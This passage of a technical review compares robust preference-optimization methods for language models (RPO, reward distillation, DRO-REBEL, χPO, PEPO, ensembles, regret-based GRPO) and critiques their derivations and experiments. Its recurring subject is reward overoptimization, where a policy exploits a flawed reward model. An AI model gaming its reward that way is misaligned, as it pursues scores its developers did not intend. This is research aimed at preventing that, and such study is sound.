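Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, and $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the ordinary reward-model loss. A larger $\eta$ lets the adversary fit the comparisons less closely. Without the baseline, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without increasing $\mathcal{L}_R$, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

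If a response appears in no comparison, the adversary can give it the lowest possible reward without penalty, so a policy that relies on such responses does badly.

Solving this directly would require a search over rewards for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues swap the order, so that the reward comes first and the policy responds to it. The best response has the closed form from the first section, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. What remains is

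$$\min_r\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_R(r)+\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]\Big\}$$

Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$ turns the first term into the DPO loss. In the second term $\beta\log Z$ cancels, and apart from a constant the result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)\big]$$

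The new term is the usual loss for imitating written demonstrations. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). It uses the preferred responses in the data as the baseline, so training needs neither a reward model nor new samples.

The swap is valid if the set of reward functions is compact and, roughly, convex. Rewards that are linear in fixed features with bounded weights qualify, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't form a convex set. The policy must also be free to be any distribution over the responses that the reference policy can produce. For real language models, the derivation therefore motivates the loss but doesn't prove that minimizing it solves the original problem.

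### What imitation does for an uncovered response

In the earlier example, the data show only that a beat b, and DPO leaves the probability of the worst response, c, undetermined. The imitation term adds $-\eta\beta\log\pi(a)$ to the loss. If every response has its own adjustable score, the new loss has a single optimum for any positive weight, which is to always answer a.

With the shared parameter that raises c's score twice as fast as a's, the weight matters. Minimizing the RPO loss over that parameter with $\beta=1$ gives these policies:

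| Weight of the imitation term | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO, in the limit) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| 1 | 49% | 14% | 37% |

No setting of this parameter gives *a* more than 51%, so the model is an unusually hard case. It still shows that a small imitation term may only slow the drift. Fisch and colleagues prove that similar drift occurs in a simple model that treats a response as an unordered bag of words. When DPO is trained on one pair of responses of equal length, it favors strings that repeat the word most overrepresented in the preferred response.

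Liu and colleagues guarantee that the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover. They measure coverage by how wrong a reward function can be about the policy's responses, relative to the baseline's, while staying accurate on the collected pairs. A policy that always answers a is perfectly covered when the baseline is also a. For a policy that answers c, the measure is infinite because a reward function can fit the data exactly and still be wrong about c. If c were excellent, RPO would miss it, and the guarantee would still hold.

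The guarantee extends to a new mix of prompts without an ambiguity set. If the data cover the best policy, the bound on the shortfall grows by at most the largest factor by which any prompt's frequency increases. This factor is 5 when programming rises from 5% to 25% of requests. But the bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 comparisons, it exceeds 55 even under perfect coverage, although the shortfall cannot exceed 5.

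Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about seven billion parameters, with $\eta=0.005$ and the same settings for both methods. GPT-4 judged all three tests in the table.

| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head wins on held-out prompts (%) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 54.0 |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 21.2 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

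All the differences favor RPO, but they are small. Each head-to-head comparison used 150 prompts, so its standard error is about four points, and each model comes from a single training run. The preferred responses also kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, but the added term trains for this, so the higher probability is weak evidence that the policy's own responses improved.

### Copying an explicit reward model

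Fisch and colleagues keep the offline training of DPO but replace the human label with the score difference from an explicit reward model $\hat r$. The policy's implicit reward has to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(\hat r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

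This method is called reward distillation. Suppose one annotator preferred the first response and the reward model scores it 2 points higher than the second. DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin indefinitely, whereas distillation's loss is lowest when the margin is 2. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and developers need to run it only once on each response in the training set.

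If the pairs cover every possible response, the distilled policy is exactly the one ideal reinforcement learning would find for $\hat r$. If the only pair is a and b, the probability of c remains as unconstrained as before. Developers could fix this without new human labels by sampling c from the reference policy and scoring it with the reward model. The policy would then inherit any error in that score.

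To allow for such errors, Fisch and colleagues use several reward models $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and maximize the policy's worst-case advantage over the reference policy. They turn this into the loss

$$\min_i\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r_i,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

For each minibatch, the minimum selects the reward model that the policy already matches best. The caution comes from the second term, a forward KL penalty that averages over responses from the reference policy instead of the trained policy.

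According to the theorem behind this loss, the best cautious policy is the optimal policy for one of the $K$ reward models, whichever is closest to the reference policy. This is false for a finite set. In the earlier example with two responses, one model scores them 2 and 0 and the other 0 and 2. If the reference policy produces each response half the time, keeping that policy guarantees an advantage of 0. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for either model produces the response that model scores higher 88% of the time, and its worst-case value after the KL penalty is −1.09. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, as Liu and colleagues do, but the swap isn't justified here because two separate reward models don't form a convex set. The theorem becomes correct if the adversary may also choose any weighted average of the models. In this example, the equal average scores both responses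 1, so its optimal policy is the reference policy.

Fisch and colleagues also add the forward KL penalty to ordinary DPO and call the result pessimistic DPO. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ is the same as imitating samples from the reference policy, so pessimistic DPO is RPO with the reference policy as the baseline. In the three-response example, when each response has its own score, pessimistic DPO keeps c at exactly its reference probability of 10%, however small $\gamma$ is. With $\gamma=0.1$, a gets 86% and b gets 4%. Imitating the preferred response instead removes c altogether, which is better here but would be worse if c were good.

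### Training on summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. They first trained an oracle reward model on the human comparisons and relabeled every pair with it, so that they knew the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens.

They then selected training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. Every policy and reward model started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model. Besides DPO, the baselines included identity preference optimization (IPO), which pushes every pair toward the same fixed margin. The researchers tried seven values of $\beta$ for each DPO variant and seven values of IPO's parameter, then chose among them using validation data.

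For each training set, they built the ensemble by drawing five subsets and training a reward model on each. The longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the subset. They scored each policy by the average oracle reward of its summaries minus that of the fine-tuned starting model.

All the methods improved on the starting model at every level of bias, but their ranking changed:

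| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | Every distillation method beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01); the ensemble was generally best |
| Above 60% | Distillation from a single reward model was best and beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01) |

Pessimistic DPO, which uses no explicit reward model, did not improve on the distillation methods. The explicit reward model therefore seems to have mattered more than the forward KL penalty.

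The harder settings are also further from the oracle's own preferences. A share of 20% is 41 points below the oracle's 61%, while a share of 80% is 19 points above it. The oracle labels pairs the same way in every setting, so only the mix of pairs changes. Worst-case reweighting is meant for this kind of shift, but the experiment did not include a robust DPO loss.

The ensemble's designers knew that length was the problem, an advantage that developers often lack. Each subset reweights two known groups, the pairs that the longer summary won and those that it lost. Changing the first group's share from 20% to 80% shifts the distribution by 0.6 in total variation distance, much further than random resampling would. It also discards data. If the longer summary wins only 6,000 of 30,000 comparisons, a subset in which it wins 80% can contain at most 7,500.

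When the training data usually favored shorter summaries, the policy often most closely matched a reward model biased toward longer ones. Fisch and colleagues suggest that this explains the ensemble's success. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain, which fits the idea that the members must differ in their length bias.

Without an artificial bias, the benefit nearly disappeared. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as judge, the ensemble method beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. When compared directly, the ensemble method won 49.7% of the time and DPO won 46.9%, while single-model distillation and DPO tied.

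### Robust regression on fresh responses

The distillation loss can also be used with responses sampled from the policy during training. REBEL, a method from 2024, samples two responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, scores them with a reward function, and fits the next policy to the difference between the scores. It uses the same squared loss, with $\pi_t$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This avoids the complications of PPO, but it again requires a reward function and sampling during training.

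Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace REBEL's average loss with a worst-case loss. Their method, DRO-REBEL, has three versions. The KL and Wasserstein versions work like KLDPO and WDPO, respectively. The chi-squared version also gives more weight to badly fitted pairs, but less steeply than the KL version.

These adversaries attack only the policy's fit to the reward, so they don't correct errors in the reward itself. In the earlier example, one response has a reference probability of 0.01 and a mistaken score of 6, and every other response scores 0. With $\beta=1$, the policy that produces this response 80% of the time matches every score difference exactly, so its loss is zero on every pair and all three robust losses are zero too. A second exact round starting from this policy raises the probability above 99.9%,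 because $T$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $T$.

Letting the adversary change the scores wouldn't help either. If it can shift the score differences by up to $\varepsilon$ in root mean square, the worst-case loss is $(\sqrt{L}+\varepsilon)^2$, where $L$ is the ordinary loss, so the same policy minimizes both losses.

Xu and colleagues left open whether robust training must learn more slowly from data than ordinary DPO. Sahu and Wells make progress on this question by proving that the Wasserstein and KL versions of DRO-REBEL match ordinary DPO's faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$. They point out that the earlier proof applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters that depend on the data, and they supply the missing step. In their introduction, they extend the faster rate to robust DPO, but in their later discussion they say only that they expect the argument to carry over.

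The faster rate requires pairs sampled from the current policy to cover every direction in the feature space, in every round and under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This becomes harder as training succeeds, because the two responses in a pair differ less often. Once a policy gives one response 98% of the time, two samples differ in at most 4% of cases.

Sahu and Wells first repeated the test with fear and anger that Xu and colleagues had used. Ordinary REBEL, like DPO, got steadily worse as the mixture shifted toward anger. WDPO and KLDPO did somewhat better, the Wasserstein and KL versions of DRO-REBEL did better still, and the chi-squared version was the most stable. In tests with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, robust REBEL also did better than robust DPO on quality measures that the model had not trained on.

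The comparison with robust DPO gives REBEL an advantage because REBEL receives numerical rewards for fresh responses. Ordinary REBEL is the fairer baseline, but all the runs used the same hyperparameters, so they don't show whether a smaller step would have made it equally stable.

There is also a mistake in the formula for the chi-squared version, which is printed as

$$\min_u\Big\{u+\sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-u)_+^2\big]}\Big\}$$

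For any radius below 0.5, this falls without limit as $u$ decreases. The factor should be $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which gives a worst case of 0.92 at a radius of 0.25 for the four comparisons from the first section. Unless the code differs from the formula, the most stable method in the experiment was not minimizing a chi-squared worst case.

### Caution without a reward model

Other methods still use offline comparisons but change how DPO treats uncertain responses. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in the DPO loss with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty. The extra term grows in proportion to the probability ratio, so it heavily penalizes large increases in a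 response's probability. In the example with the mistaken score of 6, the optimal policy would produce the response 5% of the time instead of 80%.

The change doesn't fix the problem in the three-response example, because the loss still falls to zero as the probability of b goes to zero, regardless of the probability of c. The guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the responses in the data came from the reference policy.

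*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) subtracts a learned quantity, the anchor, from the implicit reward and interprets it as an uncertainty penalty. But the anchor depends only on the prompt and the policy, so it lowers the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally. It can change how strongly an example affects training, but it can't penalize an uncertain response more than other responses to the same prompt.

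The ensemble of DPO policies that Barla and colleagues train on separate shares of the data does distinguish between responses. Their method, PEPO, applies the lowest-score rule to the members' implicit rewards. Apart from a correction that puts the members on a common scale, the final policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

A response remains likely only if every member of the ensemble gives it a high probability. Suppose only one of two members receives the comparison of a and b. With the shared parameter, that member ends at 18% for a, 1% for b and 81% for c, while the other stays at the reference policy's 45%, 45% and 10%. Taking the minimum for each response and rescaling gives 62%, 3% and 34%. The ensemble removes more than half of the drift toward c, but c is still more than three times as likely as under the reference policy.

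To sample from this policy exactly, developers draw a response from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response, divided by the probability from the member that produced it. In the example, they would accept 29% of draws and so need between three and four draws per answer on average. They need more draws when the members disagree more strongly. A faster version combines the members token by token but has a somewhat lower win rate.

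Barla and colleagues compared the faster version with χPO and with DPO plus an imitation term, as in RPO. They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. The table shows each method's percentage win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 at that method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
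| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

They say PEPO leads because the other two methods lose their guarantees when the data come from unknown models. This explanation clearly applies to χPO, but it is less convincing for the imitation term, because that term needs only samples of the preferred responses, which the data always contain.

PEPO's guarantee doesn't depend on where the responses came from, but it covers only a lookup-table policy, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses. For text, that number is too large for the bound to be useful, so here too the evidence comes from experiments. With enough ensemble members, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level over several epochs, whereas DPO's rose and then fell sharply.

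## Whether ensembles and penalties match distributional robustness at lower cost

An adversary that reweights comparisons adds only a sorting step to each batch, whereas an ensemble adds whole reward models, so distributional robustness takes less compute. The gap narrows when developers have to search for a good radius. The methods also protect against different errors, so comparing their compute is useful only alongside their effects on the policy.

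### What each method costs

The table counts the work for one training run with five ensemble members and settings chosen in advance.

| Method | Reward models trained | Scoring passes per response | Extra work per batch | New responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 1 | 1 | None | Yes |
| Worst-case reweighting of the reward model | 1 | 1 | Sort the losses | Only in the second stage |
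| Five separate reward models | 5 | 5 | Combine five scores | Yes |
| Five heads on one network | 1 | 1 | Combine five scores | Yes |
| Five reward models with averaged weights | 5 | 1 | None | Yes |
| Distillation from five reward models | 5 | 5, once per stored response | Compare five losses | No |
| DPO with worst-case reweighting | 0 | 0 | Sort the losses | No |
| DPO with an imitation term | 0 | 0 | Almost none | No |

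Mandal and colleagues' robust version of PPO also requires no extra generation, because its adversary reweights responses that PPO already samples. Robust DPO based on Wasserstein distance takes more compute than the table indicates, because it needs an additional gradient with respect to the comparisons.

The computation added by scoring each response with five reward models instead of one depends on their size. A network performs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it, so generating a response and updating the policy on it takes about eight operations per policy parameter for each token. Scoring with one reward model as large as the policy raises the total to ten, and scoring with five raises it to eighteen, which is 80% more than with one. If each reward model is a tenth of the policy's size, the increase is only about 10%. In practice, the extra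 passes take up a smaller share of the time than of the operations, because generation is slow relative to the number of operations it performs.

Choosing a radius can take enough training time to cancel the advantage of reweighting. Each radius requires a new reward model, and Mandal and colleagues tried six. At about six hours per model, one run per radius takes about 36 hours, compared with 30 for a five-member ensemble. Robust DPO took about five hours per run, so six radii would also take about 30. Ensembles have settings too, but the lowest-score rule has nothing to set, and developers can change the size of a variance penalty without retraining any reward model, although they need a new policy run to test each change.

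### The first tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with the setup from Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization. They used a gold model with seven billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five small reward models on those labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

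In the first experiment, reward models selected the best of up to 12,500 responses from a fixed policy. The final gold score was about 30% higher with ensembles than the average for their individual members when labels were clean, and 75% higher when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or a variance penalty prevented it.

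Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Both cautious rules reduced it, but they stopped it only when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Four ensemble members did about as well as five, while three did worse, so a developer could use four and save a fifth of the compute.

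Disagreement between ensemble members helps explain the result. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of 2.5 when PPO maximized the mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty. A policy that maximizes the mean seems to move toward responses that some members overrate.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. They also compared ensembles whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seed, like those of Coste and colleagues, with more compute-intensive ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. When three-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for one with different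 pretraining seeds.

An ensemble whose members share pretraining takes less compute to train, but it misses many errors because its members make the same ones. A reward model gave its top choice among 64 summaries an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning gave that summary 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. Varying only the fine-tuning therefore exposed less than half of the score inflation that varying the pretraining exposed.

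With reinforcement learning, ensembles allowed a weaker KL penalty but still failed when the penalty became too weak. On the helpfulness task with 220-million-parameter reward models, a single model achieved its best gold reward, 1.43, at a KL coefficient of 0.1. The mean of five independently pretrained models reached 1.75 at a coefficient of 0.05. At 0.025, the gold reward fell to 1.22 with the ensemble and −0.35 with a single model.

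Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rule for combining reward models' scores mattered much less than in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. On summaries, using the lowest score from the independently pretrained three-billion-parameter models gave a win rate of 88.3%, slightly below that from using their mean. More cautious rules helped a little, and only with smaller reward models. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging different models rather than from combining their scores more cautiously.

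### Five small reward models or one larger one

Neither paper directly addresses whether a developer should use the same computation on a larger reward model, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. The table gives win rates in percent for best-of-64 summaries and best-of-32 helpfulness responses. Both ensembles use the mean score.

| Task and model sizes | Five with different fine-tuning | Five with different pretraining | One larger model |
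|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 5 × 220 million or 770 million | 70.0 | 72.1 | 79.2 |
| Summaries, 5 × 770 million or 3 billion | 81.4 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Helpfulness, 5 × 220 million or 770 million | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Helpfulness, 5 × 770 million or 3 billion | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.9 |

The single model has fewer parameters than the ensemble in every row, yet it always beats the ensemble whose members were fine-tuned differently and loses only once to the ensemble whose members were pretrained differently. The judge may favor the single model somewhat, because the judge is an even larger model from the same family and was trained on the same comparisons.

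Ensembles of independently pretrained models have more of an advantage in reinforcement learning. On summaries, the best gold reward across KL coefficients was 2.04 for an ensemble of five such models with 770 million parameters each, and 1.73 for a single model with three billion. On helpfulness, the single model was slightly ahead, at 2.32 against 2.29. Developers who already have a suitable larger network should probably try it before an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning. Pretraining a larger network from scratch is expensive, as Coste and colleagues point out, but pretraining five small ones is expensive too.

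### Which uncertainty estimates are accurate

A cheap uncertainty penalty can replace an ensemble only if it is large where the reward is wrong. *RewardUQ* tests this on pairs with known labels. Each method produces an interval for each response's reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. With a share $A$ of correct predictions, a share $C$ of predictions that are confident and correct, and a share $F$ that are confident and wrong, the score is

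$$\frac{C}{A+0.2\,(1-A)}-\frac{F}{(1-A)+0.2\,A}$$

Suppose two reward models are each right on 80% of pairs. One is always confident and scores 0.40. The other is confident on only 65% of pairs: 60% where it is right and 5% where it is wrong. It scores 0.58 because most of its mistakes are on pairs where it is not confident.

The experiments trained on three preference data sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested on RewardBench. The Bayesian last layer, one of the methods that needs the least compute, scored highest in most settings, but several small heads on a shared network beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods need a starting model already tuned for reward modeling to do well, and the one in these tests had been trained on 26 million comparisons. The estimate takes little compute partly because someone else had already trained that model.

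This score improved less and less as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The intervals looked well calibrated for every method, with errors below 0.01. However, that measure counts only intervals that are too narrow, so an interval covering every possible reward would have no error.

A different single-model penalty comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train the reward model to compress each response into a vector $z$ that keeps what predicts the preference label and discards the rest. During reinforcement learning they penalize the squared Mahalanobis distance

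$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of these vectors for the starting policy's responses. Across four language models and 15 data sets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from this mean, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed near it.

The formula closely resembles the squared uncertainty of the Bayesian last layer, but it is large for anything the starting policy rarely writes, whereas the Bayesian version is large in directions that the comparisons don't cover. It would therefore also penalize an excellent new kind of response that annotators had compared many times. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective within the compressed space, which connects it to the worst-case methods but doesn't make the space itself reliable.

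### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yikai Wang, Shang Liu and Jose Blanchet, tests ensembles against an adversary that changes the learned rewards and argues that most worst-case training protects the wrong quantity.

For a given prompt, $\hat r_i$ is the learned reward of response $i$. The adversary may replace these rewards with any $s_i$ that satisfy $\sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \rho$, where $\rho$ is the radius. Wang and colleagues begin with a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions, but a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward of each response, so the ball reduces to this simpler set.

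The usual robust objective maximizes the worst-case value. To hurt a policy $\pi$ most, the adversary spends the whole radius on lowering the reward of its most likely response, which gives

$$\max_\pi\;\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\rho\,\max_i\pi_i\Big\}$$

The penalty depends only on the highest probability a policy gives to any response. A policy that gives an excellent response 90% of the time is penalized as much as one that gives a terrible response 90% of the time, so training spreads out the probability even where the reward model is right. Kim and colleagues make a related criticism of robust DPO with broad ambiguity sets, which they say can waste effort on irrelevant cases and slow improvement on the actual data.

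Regret compares the policy with the best response under the same rewards. If that response is $i$, the adversary does most damage by raising its reward by $\rho$. This adds $\rho$ to the reward of the best response but only $\rho\pi_i$ to the policy's own average. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i+\rho\,(1-\pi_i)\big\}-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j$$

A policy can lower it by giving more probability to high-scoring responses it rarely produces. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table gives each response's probability under the best policy for each objective.

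| Radius | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58%, 33%, 8% |

Both objectives spread the probability as the radius grows, but the regret policy still favors higher-scoring responses. If the scores are right, its average reward at a radius of 4 is 1.5, compared with 1.0 for the other policy.

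Wang and colleagues prove that when the reward model ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy always has at least as high a true reward as the value policy, even if the sizes of the model's scores are wrong. But a correct ranking rules out the error that causes overoptimization. With a correct ranking and no KL penalty, always giving the top-scoring response is optimal, so ordinary training needs no protection. The theorem therefore shows only that protecting regret gives up no more true reward than protecting value when neither is necessary.

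A single overrated response reverses the comparison. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, and the reward model scores one at 6 and the others at 0. Once the radius exceeds 6, the worst-case-value policy gives every response a probability of 1%. The regret policy gives the high scorer a probability of 100% until the radius reaches 594, because spreading even a little probability over the other 99 lowers the expected learned score by more than it reduces the worst-case loss from reward errors. If the high scorer's true reward is −1 and the others' are 0, the expected reward is −1 under the regret policy and −0.01 under the worst-case-value policy.

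A second argument in the paper uses coverage. The adversary can change a reward more if the response is rare in the data, and the paper bounds how far each method's policy falls short of the best one. The bound for worst-case value depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The bound for regret depends on the difference between the best policy and its plausible rivals, so responses that both produce equally often cancel. This makes the regret bound tighter when the rivals are similar to the best policy, but it can be looser when a rival favors responses that are rare in the data. Suppose the best policy always gives a response that makes up 45% of the data, while a plausible rival always gives one that makes up 1%. With an average reward error of $\varepsilon$, the shortfall is then at most $4.4\varepsilon$ for worst-case value and $200\varepsilon$ for regret.

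### The regret method in practice

A language model has far too many possible responses to solve this problem directly. Wang and colleagues instead modify group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and judges each one against the group's average. For a group of $G$ responses, they replace each reward by

$$\hat r_k+\tilde\rho\,G\,w_k\,\tilde\pi_k,\qquad w_k\propto\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r_k-\tilde\rho\,\tilde\pi_k}{\tau}\Big)$$

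Here $\tilde\pi_k$ is the response's share of the group's total probability, the weights $w_k$ sum to one, $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled radius, and $\tau$ controls how widely the bonus spreads. The method needs no extra models or samples and adds negligible arithmetic. In the best version, the radius grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the reasoning that the reward model becomes less reliable there.

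In the benchmark, the policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters and agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. No method used a KL penalty. The table shows each method's highest gold reward relative to the starting policy, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |
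| Information-bottleneck penalty | 0.87 | 44.7 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Penalty on tokens unlike the training data | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Only the full regret method beat GRPO, which has no protection against errors in the reward. Both ensembles did worse than PPO and GRPO, the opposite of what Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. found.

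The choice of ensemble members may explain this reversal. PPO and GRPO used a model already trained for reward modeling, which Wang and colleagues trained further on 20,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. The ensemble consisted of five other small networks without that earlier training. The earlier experiments compared an ensemble with its own members, whereas this one compares it with a different and perhaps better reward model. The information-bottleneck entry uses an older penalty from the same line of work, so it doesn't test the Mahalanobis penalty either.

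Worst-case value was also at a disadvantage because it was given the same information about the radius as the regret method, although the two respond to it very differently. At a radius of zero, the worst-case correction disappears, which should leave GRPO with a score of 1.27. The method's score of 0.79 therefore suggests that the radius was much too large for it, and a smaller one would probably have brought it close to GRPO.

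By contrast, Wang and colleagues tuned the regret method carefully. They describe using the gold model to estimate a starting radius and choose the other settings. They tried 20 combinations of radius growth and temperature for the winning version alone and report no similar search for the baselines. The ensemble's variance penalty had a fixed weight of 1. The gold model never supplied rewards for training, but a developer without one couldn't tune the method this way.

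Each method's peak reward is also taken at the point in training where its gold score is highest. The peak doesn't show how far quality falls afterwards, which matters more to a developer who can't see the gold score and may train past the peak. An ensemble with a lower peak could still be the safer choice if its decline is slower. The table of peak rewards has no error margins, so it is hard to judge how much of the 0.16 lead over GRPO is due to chance.

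The bonus itself was also probably close to zero in many groups. With 16 equally likely responses and a radius of 40, as in the fixed-radius version, the average bonus is 2.5. But if one response is a million times less likely than another in the group, it takes nearly all the weight, and its tiny probability cancels its bonus. If the scores differ by at most 2 and $\tau$ is 2, no response then receives a bonus above 0.002. Over 128 tokens, the maximum length here, an average difference of only 0.11 in log probability per token produces such a ratio, so it should be common. Unless the code computes the probabilities differently, the improvement over GRPO would therefore need another explanation.

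A better reward model reduced the need for any of these methods. The methods gave similar results with a 435-million-parameter proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs. The small proxy, before its additional training, agreed on 73.6% of pairs, and overoptimization was more severe. This fits the rough comparison of model sizes above, where one larger reward model often did as well as five small ones.

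### The missing comparison

No study seems to compare worst-case reward-model training, robust DPO and ensembles with equal data and computation. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues comes closest for the two-stage route, but its adversary changes rewards after the reward model is trained. None of its reward models were trained with worst-case weights over comparisons, and it includes no version of DPO. The length-bias experiment described earlier compares an ensemble with DPO, but not with robust DPO.

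For direct preference optimization (DPO), Jian and Yang compared ordinary DPO with WDPO, Dr. DPO and their own method, using the same one-billion-parameter model, data and training schedule. The differences were small on most of their general benchmarks. In their tests under distribution shift, the average gain was larger for models that had been less accurate with ordinary DPO, so a robust loss may help less when a model already does well.

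Sahu and Wells provide the closest comparison between a robust loss and a method that relies on a reward function. They trained Llama models on Anthropic's comparisons and measured win rates.

| Method | One billion parameters | Eight billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, without an adversary | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |

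KLDPO has a slightly higher win rate than ordinary REBEL at both sizes, although Sahu and Wells write that every version of REBEL beat every version of DPO. The differences are well within the margins of error. KLDPO needs neither a reward function nor new responses, so in this experiment reweighting the comparisons gave a similar improvement with fewer resources. Sahu and Wells report larger gains from combining REBEL with an adversary, but that requires both the reward function and new responses.
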